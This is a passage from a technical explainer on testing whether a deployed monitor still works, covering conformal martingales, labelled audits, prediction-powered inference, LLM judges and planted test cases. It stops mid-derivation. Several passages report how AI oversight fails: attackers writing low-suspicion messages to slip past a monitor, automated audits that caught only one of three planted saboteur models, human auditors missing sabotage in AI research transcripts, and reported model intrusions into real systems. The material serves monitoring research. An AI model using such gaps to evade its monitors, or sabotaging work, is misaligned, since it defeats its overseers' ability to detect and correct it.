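Repeating a test creates more false alarms. An operator who runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate once a month on healthy data has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If the test runs daily, a false alarm is almost certain. The operator could use a stricter level for each test, but would need to decide in advance how many times to run it.

Conformal test martingales avoid this problem by treating the test as a gambling game. The first step converts each new case into a conformal p-value, which shows how its score ranks among the earlier ones:

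p = (number of higher scores + u × number of equal scores) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of earlier scores, the count of equal scores includes the new case's own, and u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If a new case has the tenth-highest of 1,000 different scores, p is between 0.009 and 0.010. Under exchangeability every rank is equally likely, so p is uniform between 0 and 1 and has, for example, a 1% chance of falling below 0.01. If each new case joins the comparison set for the next one, the p-values are also independent, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains.

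An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the p-values are not uniform. Before each case, the gambler chooses a betting function f, and the stake is multiplied by f(p) when the new p-value p arrives. The function can never be negative, and the area under its curve between 0 and 1 must be 1. The average multiplier is therefore 1 when p is uniform, which makes the game fair. In that case the stake is a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its current value.

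One suitable function is f(p) = 0.5/√p. It multiplies the stake by 5 when p is 0.01, leaves it unchanged when p is 0.25, and halves it when p is 1. Four unusually high scores in a row might have this effect:

| Case | p-value | Multiplier | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 5 | 25 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 62.5 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 156.25 |

Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often this happens by luck. If the game is fair, the chance that a stake of 1 *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the stake reaches 100. The game is still fair, so the average final stake can't exceed 1. If the gambler reaches 100 with probability q, those wins alone contribute at least 100q to the average, so q can't exceed 1%. An operator who sets the alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm over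 the monitor's whole lifetime, however often they look. In the table, the alarm goes off at the fourth case.

*Testing randomness* (2019) applies the method to 9,298 handwritten digits in their original order. The stake grew enough to reject exchangeability, and the case for retraining a classifier was clear by about the 2,400th digit.

### Slow alarms and wrong bets

The lifetime guarantee delays alarms. With f(p) = 0.5/√p, an ordinary case reduces the natural logarithm of the stake by about 0.19 on average, so after 100 ordinary cases the stake has typically fallen from 1 to around four billionths. If every p-value then drops to 0.01, the gambler needs 15 cases to reach 100, while a gambler who started at the moment of the change would need three.

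A common remedy, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, adds a stake of 1 at every case and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold c. The delay in detecting a change no longer grows with each month that passes before the change, but the guarantee against false alarms is weaker. If the data don't change, the average wait for a false alarm is at least c cases. At 10,000 cases a month, a threshold of 20,000 could mean a false alarm every two months on average.

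The choice of bet also determines which changes the test can detect. Betting with the function 0.5/√p makes money when new cases score unusually high. If attackers learn to write messages with unusually low suspicion scores, the p-values cluster near 1 and the gambler loses money. Practical versions of the test spread the stake over several bets, including some on high p-values. But no bet on the scores can reveal the failure in the running example, where 200 good cases gave way to bad ones with the same scores, because the p-values remain uniform.

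Even the guarantee on false alarms depends on the scores being exchangeable while the system is healthy, and this can fail for mundane reasons. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, studied models that forecast the next 96 steps of a series, such as electricity use. If a model makes a new forecast at every step, consecutive forecasts are checked against 95 of the same values. One surprising value then affects up to 96 scores in a row, and the test can count it repeatedly as evidence of a change.

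Han and colleagues isolated this effect in a simulation where nothing changed and the scoring model was exactly right. With a 5% limit on the lifetime chance of a false alarm, at most about three of 60 runs should have raised one. Two or three did when each forecast used separate values, but 58 or 59 did when the values overlapped. Using only forecasts 96 steps apart restored the guarantee but discarded most of the data.

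They also found that a problem can be harder to detect when the monitored model keeps learning. After a lasting change, the updated model's errors looked normal again within 96 steps, while a frozen copy's errors stayed high. A monitor that tracked only the updated model's errors would have had little time to detect the change.

### Adapting to mild shifts: WATCH

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) try to keep the betting method from raising an alarm over changes that a model can handle. Their example is an imaginary model that predicts sepsis from a patient's age alone. No alarm is needed if a hospital begins to treat more young adults, whose risk is low and easy to predict. An alarm is needed if the hospital begins to treat patients much older than those in the model's training data, or if a new microbe makes children severely ill.

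WATCH reweights the earlier cases to resemble the new ones. Suppose young adults rise from 20% to 40% of patients. Each young adult among the earlier patients then gets a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2, and every other earlier patient gets a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. These weights are used to rank the new score when computing the conformal p-value. If only the mix of ages has changed and the weights are right, the p-values are uniform again and the stake doesn't grow. In practice, nobody knows the right weights, so WATCH trains a small classifier to tell earlier inputs from new ones and derives the weights from its output.

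A second martingale bets only on the inputs, without reweighting them. Comparing the two gives a rough diagnosis:

| Inputs-only martingale | Weighted martingale | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Quiet | Mild covariate shift |
| Rises | Alarm | Covariate shift too severe to adapt to |
| Quiet | Alarm | Concept shift |

The diagnosis could be wrong if two things change at the same time. For example, if older patients and a new microbe arrived in the same week, both martingales would rise, and the operator might blame the patients' ages.

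WATCH also needs labels. The weighted martingale's score is the difference between the prediction and the true outcome, so it can detect the new microbe only after the hospital learns which children became ill. The inputs-only martingale doesn't need labels, but it can't detect a concept shift.

In one experiment, Prinster and colleagues introduced a harmless covariate shift after 500 cases of survey data on medical spending. The ordinary martingale raised an unnecessary alarm, but the weighted one didn't. In another, they brightened a growing share of photographs by increasing amounts. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm at the mildest level they tested, while the weighted one did so only at the most severe.

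They also measured how quickly the method detected concept shifts in three datasets. With a lifetime false-alarm limit of 1%, the weighted martingale needed an average of 116 to 190 cases, whereas a method that tracks the error rate directly needed 537 to 803. Ordinary martingales were about as fast as weighted ones, so the benefit of the weights is fewer unnecessary alarms. These delays don't include any wait for the labels.

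The theory behind WATCH had an unstated assumption. The first four versions of the paper claimed that the weighted p-values were independent under conditions that were insufficient. The researchers found the gap while using Claude Opus 5 to review the proof. The corrected theorem requires that each new case not depend on the order of the earlier values, though it may depend on the values themselves. The covariate shifts in the experiments meet this condition, so the results stand.

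### Estimating accuracy without labels

An operator usually cares more about how accurate the monitor is now than about whether the data have changed. Average thresholded confidence, a method from Garg and colleagues, estimates that accuracy directly as the share of new cases whose confidence exceeds a cut-off. It assumes that this share will keep matching the share of cases the monitor gets right.

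How well the method works varies even between similar datasets. *ALSA* (2025) tested it on two newly collected sets of photographs showing the same ten kinds of object as the original dataset. Its estimates were off by 1.3 percentage points on one set and 4.6 on the other. Averaging the model's confidence gave larger errors, of 4.8 and 8.0 points. The error also depends on how confidence is defined, and an operator without labels wouldn't know which definition to trust. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), a test on the two rarest classes in a heart-imaging task gave an average error of 3.2 points with one definition and 18.8 with another.

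Another approach tracks how often two models trained in different ways disagree. If they begin to disagree more often, at least one of them is probably getting worse. This assumes that the models don't make the same mistakes. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that agreement can rise even when the predictions are consistently wrong, and proposes adding a large general-purpose model as an outside source. This instead assumes that the general model's knowledge covers the new cases.

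Nguyen and colleagues' method, CALD, can also detect a change by retraining a single model to contradict itself. It is designed for models that predict from tables of data. CALD sets aside some old cases with known answers, then briefly retrains the last part of the model to stay right on these cases while contradicting its original answers on the new batch. If the new cases resemble the old ones, these goals conflict and the model gets worse on the old cases. If the new cases are very different, the model can change its answers on them with little loss of accuracy on the old ones. CALD therefore raises an alarm when the retrained model does unusually *well* on the old cases, compared with earlier trials in which both sets were old.

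The researchers tried CALD on two models. With whichever model worked better for each shift, it detected at least 99% of the altered batches in six of the seven harmful shifts and 71% in the other. It raised no alarm on at least 92% of batches in four of the seven harmless shifts. But on bank-marketing data, where accuracy fell by only 4.4 points, it raised an alarm at least 98% of the time with either model. An operator also wouldn't know in advance which model would work better. The researchers had tuned the method for these results using data they knew had shifted, though a fixed setting gave similar results on average.

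CALD also assumes that cases that differ from the old ones tend to be harder for the model. Nguyen and colleagues say that pure label shift, concept shift and adversarial inputs are outside CALD's scope.

In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) reproduce the observed shift on old labelled data and measure how it affects the model. This requires knowing what caused the shift. For example, the average recorded weight of a hospital's patients might rise because heavier patients are arriving, or because one clinic has started entering pounds as kilograms. The average could be the same in both cases, but in the second the model is receiving wrong weights, and the remedy is to fix the clinic's form. In experiments with simulated faults, distinguishing real changes from recording errors generally improved the estimates of the model's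 accuracy.

### Algorithms that certify a result or refuse

These estimates work when their assumptions hold, but give no warning when they don't. *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) introduced testable learning, which requires an algorithm to check the assumption its guarantee depends on. The algorithm must either produce a result that meets the guarantee or reject the data.

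Fully checking an assumption about the data often takes too many cases to be feasible. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) gives the example of testing whether all combinations of n yes-or-no features are equally common. This takes on the order of 2^(n/2) cases, or about a quadrillion for 100 features. With far fewer, almost no combination appears twice, so data drawn from a random half of the combinations look the same as data drawn from all of them. Bun and colleagues show that testing becomes feasible if it is limited to differences that some simple rule, such as a small decision tree, could detect. The number of cases needed then depends on how complex the rules are. A pass means only that no rule of that kind can distinguish the data from what was assumed.

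Rubinfeld and Vasilyan use a similar shortcut. Their main example is learning a halfspace, a rule that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, as a credit score does. Some of the labels may be wrong, and the goal is a rule whose error rate is at most ε above that of the best halfspace. Fast algorithms can do this if the features follow a multidimensional bell curve, but no finite sample can fully confirm that they do. The tester checks only the low-degree moments, which are the averages of the features, of products of two features, of products of three, and so on up to a limit. They prove that matching moments are enough for the learning algorithm to work. The pair has two guarantees, both with high probability:

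- If the tester accepts the data, the learned rule is within ε of the best one, whatever the true distribution.
- If the features really do follow the assumed distribution, the tester accepts.

Without the second guarantee, a tester could satisfy the first by rejecting everything. Even with both guarantees, a tester may reject data on which the learner would have done well. *Tester-Learners for Halfspaces* (2023) reduces this problem with testers that must accept a family of distributions instead of one.

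The check can be cheap or ruinous, depending on the type of rule. In this table, n is the number of features, and the symbols Õ and Ω hide constants and slowly growing factors:

| Type of rule | Running time without the check | Running time with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces | n^Õ(1/ε²) | n^Õ(1/ε⁴), later improved to n^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Monotone functions | 2^Õ(√n/ε²) | at least 2^Ω(n) |

In a monotone function, adding a feature can change the answer from no to yes but never back. For these functions, the check raises the exponent from roughly √n to n. With 100 features, and ignoring the hidden factors and ε, the number of steps rises from about a thousand to about 10^30. Even the halfspace result is mainly theoretical, since 1/ε² is already 100 when ε is 0.1.

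*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) extended the idea to the situation monitors face, where the old data are labelled and the new data are not. The algorithm must either output a classifier with a low error rate on the *new* data or reject. If the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones, it must, with high probability, output a classifier. One version compares the moments of the new inputs with those of the old. Another uses the labelled data to locate the boundary between yes and no to within a narrow band, then checks that few new cases fall inside the band. This works because the answer is certain for cases outside the band, however much the new inputs differ from the old ones.

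Combining the two methods greatly reduces the running time for halfspaces, to n^O(log 1/ε) when a single halfspace fits both the old and the new data perfectly. Monotone functions still require at least 2^Ω(n) time. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives the first provably efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks, including a fast one for networks with a single hidden layer. These networks are far simpler than the models that companies now use as monitors.

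The certificate makes no assumption about the new inputs, but it depends on how the new labels relate to the old ones. Let λ be the lowest sum of error rates on the old and new data that any rule of the chosen type can achieve. If no single rule fits both datasets, the guaranteed error rate rises to a constant multiple of λ, plus ε. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on λ, and nobody can calculate λ without new labels.

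In the running example, suppose that a simple rule separated the old cases perfectly. If 200 of the 10,000 cases then change from good to bad but look the same, λ becomes 2%. The algorithm accepts because the inputs haven't changed. Its guarantee still holds, but now allows an error rate of some multiple of 2%. By comparison, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be wrong only 4% of the time.

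## Checking a monitor with labelled samples and planted cases

The most reliable way to learn whether a monitor still works is to get the correct answers for some of the cases it is judging now. This usually means paying people to read those cases, so an operator has to decide which ones to label and how many are enough.

### Auditing the cases that passed

Most organisations already label the cases their monitor flags, because somebody has to deal with each alarm. These labels reveal false alarms but not misses, because misses are cases the monitor did not flag. When the monitor in the running example silently degraded, its misses rose from 20 to 218, but its correct alarms rose only from 180 to 182.

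Labelling a random sample of the passed cases would expose the change. Before the failure, 20 of the 9,722 passed cases were bad, so a sample of 300 would contain about 0.6 bad cases on average. Afterwards it would contain about 6.7. If the operator raises an alarm on finding three or more, the chance of an alarm is about 2.5% for a healthy monitor and about 96% for the degraded one. The audit works for any kind of shift, as long as the sample is random and the labels are correct.

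Labelled audits also have to run on a schedule, even when no alarm has gone off. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a loop in which an alarm about drifting data triggers an audit. Labels from the audit help repair a probe that estimates whether a safety classifier's verdicts are correct, while the classifier itself stays unchanged. If no alarm goes off, no audit takes place and no labels are collected, so nobody can confirm that any drift was harmless.

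An audit can also estimate the hit rate, but it must correct for how the cases were sampled. Suppose that after the failure, staff label all 278 flagged cases and 300 of the passed ones. They find 182 hits among the flagged cases and, on average, 6.7 misses among the passed ones. Dividing 182 by 188.7 gives a hit rate of 96%, which is far too high because staff checked every flagged case but only one in 32 passed cases. Medical statisticians call this partial verification bias. Counting each miss in the sample 32.4 times corrects for it, giving 218 misses and the true hit rate of 45.5%. The estimate is still rough, since a sample with three misses would put the hit rate at 65% and one with ten would put it at 36%.

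*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) tested this kind of weighting in simulations of algorithms that search health records. The weighting removed nearly all the bias when researchers randomly chose which unflagged patients to check, using known probabilities. More bias remained when the chance of checking a patient depended on whether the patient was ill.

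### The price of rare cases

The number of cases to audit grows in proportion to the rarity of bad ones. To keep the same 2.5% and 96% in the running example, an operator would need roughly these samples:

| Bad cases per 10,000 before the failure | Passed cases to audit |
|---|---|
| 200 | 300 |
| 20 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 30,000 |

The last sample is three months of the monitor's entire traffic. An audit that finds no misses can also leave many undetected. If a sample of 300 passed cases contains no misses, the operator can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of passed cases are misses, which still allows 97 misses a month.

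Sampling is also a poor way to catch a single serious event, since an audit of one transcript in ten has only a one-in-ten chance of including it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company generally ran automated reviews after the fact, on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, before its models' intrusions into real computer systems came to light.

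When labels are scarce, a small first audit can show where to use the rest. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) applies this to records that a language model had labelled for a statistical study. In 650 audited records, people found 73 misses and 14 false positives, and the misses accounted for an estimated 91% of the bias in the study's result. The paper's rule therefore directed further audits to the unflagged records. In another test, where errors were random and false positives distorted the result more, the rule directed further audits to the flagged records when the first audit was large enough.

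### Tracking errors as labels arrive

An operator who repeats the 300-case audit every month has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the monitor stays healthy. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, offer a test that an operator can check after every label without this problem. It has four steps:

1. Measure the error rate on labelled calibration cases and calculate an upper confidence bound, U, to allow for the limited sample.
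2. Choose a tolerance, ε, for how much worse the error rate may get.
3. After each new label, update a lower confidence bound, L, on the average error rate since monitoring began.
4. Raise an alarm if L exceeds U + ε.

If U is 5% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, the alarm goes off once the operator can be confident that the error rate is above 10%. The lower bound on the error rate has to hold at all times simultaneously, and the betting methods behind Ville's inequality can provide such a bound. If the error rate never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, such as 5%.

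Harmless changes don't set off the alarm because the method measures errors rather than differences in the data. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas gave distorted images to a network trained to read clean handwritten digits. Moving the digits set off the alarm consistently, but blurring them or drawing a zigzag across them did not, even though people would probably find the moved digits the easiest of the three to read.

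Podkopaev and Ramdas assume neither covariate shift nor label shift, and they allow the data to keep drifting. They assume that cases are independent, that the loss from any single mistake is bounded, and that true labels eventually arrive. The operator also has to track the right error rate. In the running example, the overall error rate rises only from 1.2% to 3.1%, so a tolerance of 5 points would never produce an alarm. It is better to track the share of passed cases that are bad, which rises from 0.2% to 2.2%, and to set a much smaller tolerance.

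A long good record can delay the alarm, because L concerns the average since monitoring began. If the operator has audited 3,000 passed cases before the failure and 300 after it, the average miss rate across all 3,300 has risen only to about 0.4%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm when any test does. As with the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, the guarantee covers only the average wait for a false alarm, which is at least 1/δ cases if each test has a false-alarm chance of δ. Guaranteeing an average wait of 10,000 labelled cases would require a δ of 0.01%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another version, whose expected detection delay is shorter when the harm is larger.

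### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

People can label only a few hundred cases, but the monitor gives a verdict on all 10,000. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to use both without trusting the machine. Counting a bad case or a flag as 1 and a good case or a pass as 0, the simplest estimate is:

prevalence = flag rate on the unlabelled cases + average of (label − verdict) on the labelled cases

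The second term measures the monitor's bias. After the failure in the running example, a random sample of 1,000 cases, flagged or not, would contain about 21.8 misses and 9.6 false alarms. The monitor therefore undercounts bad cases by 12.2 per 1,000, or 1.22 percentage points. Adding this to the flag rate of 2.78% gives 4%, the true prevalence. Before the failure, the same calculation would have subtracted 0.78 points and given 2%.

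Prediction-powered inference requires no assumption about how the monitor works, but the labelled cases must be a random sample of current cases. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version with an adjustable weight on the machine's verdicts, so that a poor monitor counts for less. With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than one from the labels alone. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines prediction-powered inference with sequential tracking, so that machine verdicts can help raise an alarm sooner.

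The benefit of using the verdicts depends on ρ, their correlation with the labels. At best, n labels combined with the verdicts give as precise an estimate as n/(1 − ρ²) labels alone. In the running example, ρ² is 0.57 before the failure, so 1,000 labels with the verdicts can match about 2,300 without them. After the failure, ρ² falls to 0.28, and the same 1,000 labels can match only about 1,400. The verdicts therefore help less once the monitor has degraded, when the operator most needs a precise estimate.

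### Why a weak judge can't save many labels

People often use one language model to grade another, and the newest models may be better than any judge available. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, its verdicts can at best halve the number of labels needed, however many verdicts it produces.

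If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a judge that marks every answer correct will agree with the truth 90% of the time but give no information about which answers are wrong. Another judge might catch all 100 wrong answers in 1,000 but also reject 100 correct ones. This judge agrees with the truth 90% of the time too, but its ρ² is 0.44, so each label used with it is worth 1.8 labels without it. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² can't exceed one half for any judge whose agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the model's own accuracy.

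The theorem assumes that answers are either right or wrong, that people choose the labelled cases uniformly at random, and that the estimate is unbiased whatever errors the judge makes. For judges that give graded scores, Dorner and colleagues prove the limit only for prediction-powered inference, not for every method. The limit is higher for better judges, and one that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make each label worth up to four. The healthy monitor in the running example can make each label worth more than two because it judges 98.8% of cases correctly, while only 98% of cases are good.

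Their experiments used older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. The saving in labels was usually well below a factor of two, and with right-or-wrong verdicts it exceeded two only when strong models judged a much weaker one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found similar savings in simulations, where a judge with a ρ² of 0.4 made each label worth about 1.5 labels used without a judge. The theorem depends only on whether the judge or the model it grades is more accurate, and both have improved greatly since 2024.

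Dorner and colleagues point out that a judge can do better on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds assumptions about the judge's error rates to the estimate, which could save more labels if those assumptions are right.

### Reusing old labels, and a self-alarm

The cheapest approach is to measure a monitor's error rates once and keep using them. The earlier formula for working out prevalence from the alarm rate does this. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. The Rogan–Gladen correction is usually written with the specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate:

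prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (hit rate + specificity − 1)

The correction matters most when flags are rare. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a language model judged whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism, with a hit rate of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. With these figures, the correction lowers a raw rate of 5% to about 2% but leaves a raw rate of 20% almost unchanged.

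The formula for estimating prevalence sometimes gives an impossible answer. Suppose a monitor flags 3% of cases and its operator believes it has a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. The estimated prevalence is then (0.03 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.95 − 1), or −2.4%. A monitor with these error rates should flag at least 5% of cases on average even if none are bad, so the negative estimate is a sign that either an assumed rate is wrong or the sample is too small. Chance could easily explain three flags instead of five in 100 cases, but it can't plausibly explain 300 instead of 500 in 10,000.

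*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes a judge that checked whether titles recommended by language models were in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the estimate of the judge's specificity was based on only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

The self-alarm catches few failures because it goes off only when the flag rate is below the assumed false-alarm rate or above the assumed hit rate. The degraded monitor in the running example still flags 2.78% of cases. Correcting this rate with the old error rates gives a prevalence of 2%, which looks normal, while 1,000 fresh labels would have given an estimate of about 4%.

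*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the formula also becomes unstable when a monitor is barely better than chance. If the hit rate is 20% and the false-alarm rate is 10%, an error of one percentage point in the flag rate moves the estimate by ten percentage points. Using one set of calibration labels for several models assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on all of them, but Dorner and colleagues caution that a judge's bias can vary widely from model to model.

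The correction may give no estimate when the monitor flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines a chatbot that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With a measured hit rate of zero and no false alarms, the formula becomes 0/0. The gate missed the defects because it responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. Nobody had connected it to the findings of the language model judging the chatbot, which had noted a suspected bug in 125 of a larger set of 220 conversations. Reading the conversations that had passed revealed the missing connection, which no statistical correction could have found.

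### Planting cases with known answers

If bad cases are too rare to find by sampling, an operator can create some. The operator can plant a hundred of them to test the monitor's hit rate directly, however rare real ones are. A proof test does the same for an alarm that seldom has a real emergency to detect.

Many airports use planted cases to check their baggage screeners, a method called threat image projection. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices it. EU rules require many airports to retrain screeners who find too few of these images, and the screeners must pass a test before they return to work.

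Testing with planted threats assumes that they look like real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images with planted threats from a European airport. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic, because the object was badly placed or because no attacker would hide it there (for example, a gun lying on top of a small purse). They judged 65% unrealistic when the object was on loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it was in a bag. Screeners at the airport found 88% of the planted threats, which is probably higher than the share of real threats they would find. The scores may still be useful for comparing screeners, since those who find more planted threats also tend to do better on a certification test.

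Planting threats also changes how screeners perform. Screeners miss more threats when threats are rare, and one purpose of planting them is to make screeners see threats more often. An AI monitor that judges each case separately with a fixed threshold shouldn't miss a larger share of threats when they are rare, but the people who review its flags might.

AI companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, transcripts made to show what a misaligned model might do. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that the published results leave large gaps. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts but not how often the transcripts get past later filters to a human reviewer. Similarly, a correction in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) clarifies that red-teaming, in which testers deliberately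 attack a system to find its weaknesses, covered one key component of the monitoring rather than the whole system.

SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that in five months and tens of millions of coding sessions, OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and that no real conversation reached the highest severity level. GovAI notes that catching everything employees reported means little if employees notice only obvious cases. The lack of conversations at the highest severity level could mean either that there was no serious misbehaviour or that the monitor missed it.

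Planted cases can also be entire models. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes running its pre-release audit on three models that were known saboteurs. The automated auditor exposed only one. A person caught the other two by reading some of the transcripts that scored highest for concerning behaviour. Anthropic concludes that the audit would probably detect an overt saboteur, but this conclusion doesn't cover subtle ones.

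In the running example, planted cases would not reveal the failure if they were copies of old bad cases. The monitor still catches 90% of those, so it would find about 90 of 100 and pass the test. It fails on the new kind of bad case, which nobody would think to plant before finding one. The random audit of 300 passed cases can find the new kind without anyone anticipating it, because it samples from the cases that are arriving.

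Planted cases are better than labelled samples at revealing that a monitor isn't running, if someone checks that each case triggered an alarm. Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for its contractors for eleven months, while red-teamers were sending harmful requests through the same platforms. According to The Next Web's figures, the later review flagged 378 transcripts from these exercises. A working classifier would presumably have flagged many of them at the time, so comparing the exercises with the classifier's log could have exposed the fault months earlier.

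### When the labels are wrong

An audit depends on reviewers labelling cases correctly, and even a small error rate can make it unreliable when bad cases are rare. If reviewers wrongly mark 1% of good cases as bad, an audit of 300 passed cases will produce about three false misses, and the chance that a healthy monitor sets off the alarm rises from 2.5% to about 70%. If they instead overlook half of the real misses, the chance of detecting the degraded monitor falls from 96% to about 65%. A second reviewer can catch the false misses by rechecking only the few cases marked bad, but would have to reread all the others to find the overlooked misses.

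Real reviewers can do much worse than this. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors read records of AI research projects, some of which had been sabotaged. They flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged cases and 17 of 49 honest ones. If the same rates held where 1% of projects were sabotaged, 1.6% of their flags would be right. The auditors had been told to expect sabotage about half the time, so they might flag fewer projects in practice, but then they would probably miss more sabotage.

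Labels can also be biased towards the monitor's own verdicts. In the study of recommended titles, the labelling form showed people the judge's verdict, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. Hiding the verdict until the reviewer has answered is an easy precaution. Anthropic had the opposite problem when reviewing its training environments. Its automated monitors correctly flagged some environments as flawed, but Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed these flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anyone who used those reviewers' decisions as ground truth would have concluded that the monitors were raising too many false alarms.

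## Estimating judges' accuracy from their votes alone

Reviewers who label cases for an audit can be wrong too, and often nobody has a better answer key to check them against. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene proposed a way to estimate how often doctors made mistakes from only their verdicts on the same medical charts. The method assumes error independence, which means that, given the true answer, one judge's mistakes don't help predict another's.

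Suppose three judges each assess the same 10,000 cases, of which 2,000 are truly bad. Each judge is right 90% of the time on both good and bad cases, and their errors are independent. The average result looks like this:

| Votes | Cases | Truly bad |
|---|---|---|
| All three flag the case | 1,466 | 1,458 |
| Two flag it | 702 | 486 |
| One flags it | 1,998 | 54 |
| None flags it | 5,834 | 2 |

An operator without labels sees only the middle column. Dawid and Skene's method starts from a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and then repeats two steps:

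1. Calculate each judge's error rates as if the current guess were right.
2. Use those error rates to calculate the probability that each case is bad, and make these probabilities the new guess.

The majority vote treats all 702 cases with two flags as bad. After one round, the method gives each of them a 78% chance of being bad. Further rounds lower this to 69%, the correct value, and the estimated accuracy of each judge settles at 90%.

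The method estimates the judges' error rates as those that make the observed votes most likely. These estimates always lie between 0% and 100%, whether or not the judges are independent, so they can't be used to detect a lack of independence.

### Eight counters and two solutions

Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, solves the same problem with exact algebra. Three judges who each flag or pass a case can vote in eight patterns, so the method needs only eight counters. If the judges' errors are independent, the share of cases that judges 1 and 2 flag and judge 3 passes is

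P × h₁ × h₂ × (1 − h₃) + (1 − P) × f₁ × f₂ × (1 − f₃)

Here P is the prevalence of bad cases, h is a judge's hit rate, and f is a judge's false-alarm rate. The first half of the formula covers bad cases, and the second half covers good ones. The other seven patterns have similar formulas.

The eight shares must add up to one, so they supply seven separate facts. The prevalence and two rates for each of the three judges make seven unknowns. Two judges would supply only three facts about five unknowns, so the method needs at least three judges.

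Corrada-Emmanuel proves that for independent judges the equations have exactly two solutions. In the example, either 20% of cases are bad and each judge is right 90% of the time, or 80% are bad and each judge is right 10% of the time. Both solutions would produce the same votes.

The operator needs outside information to choose between them. Knowing either that bad cases are rare or that the judges are better than chance is enough, though the second is part of what the operator wanted to find out. The true label of one case that all three judges flagged would also nearly settle it, because such a case has a more than 99% chance of being bad under the correct solution and a less than 1% chance under the other.

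### Why majority voting never warns

A simpler way to grade the judges is to treat the majority vote as the truth and count how often each judge departs from it. In the example, this gives a prevalence of 21.7% instead of 20%, a hit rate of 89.2% and an accuracy on good cases of 91.5%. These estimates are slightly wrong, even though the judges are independent.

Corrada-Emmanuel's main objection to majority voting is that it gives plausible numbers however badly its assumptions fail. Each estimate is one count divided by a larger one, so it always lies between 0% and 100%. The algebraic method can produce impossible numbers, which can serve as a warning that its own assumptions have failed.

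### A negative number under a square root

The derivation of the self-alarm uses covariance, which measures how far two judges tend to flag the same cases. It is the share of cases that both judges flag, minus the product of their separate flag rates. Under independence, these quantities are:

- share that both flag = P × hᵢ × hⱼ + (1 − P) × fᵢ × fⱼ
- flag rate of judge i = P × hᵢ + (1 − P) × fᵢ

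Subtracting the product of the two flag rates from the share that both flag leaves

covariance = P(1 − P) × dᵢ × dⱼ

where d is a judge's accuracy on bad cases plus their accuracy on good cases, minus one. This is the same as the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose votes carry no information, and negative for one who is worse than chance.

Three judges have three covariances, one for each pair. Multiplying them together gives

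C = [P(1 − P)]³ × (d₁ × d₂ × d₃)²

P(1 − P) and squares can't be negative, so C can't be either. Intuitively, if judge 1 tends to agree with judges 2 and 3, and all three make their mistakes independently, judges 2 and 3 should also tend to agree with each other.

These votes on 10,000 cases break the rule:

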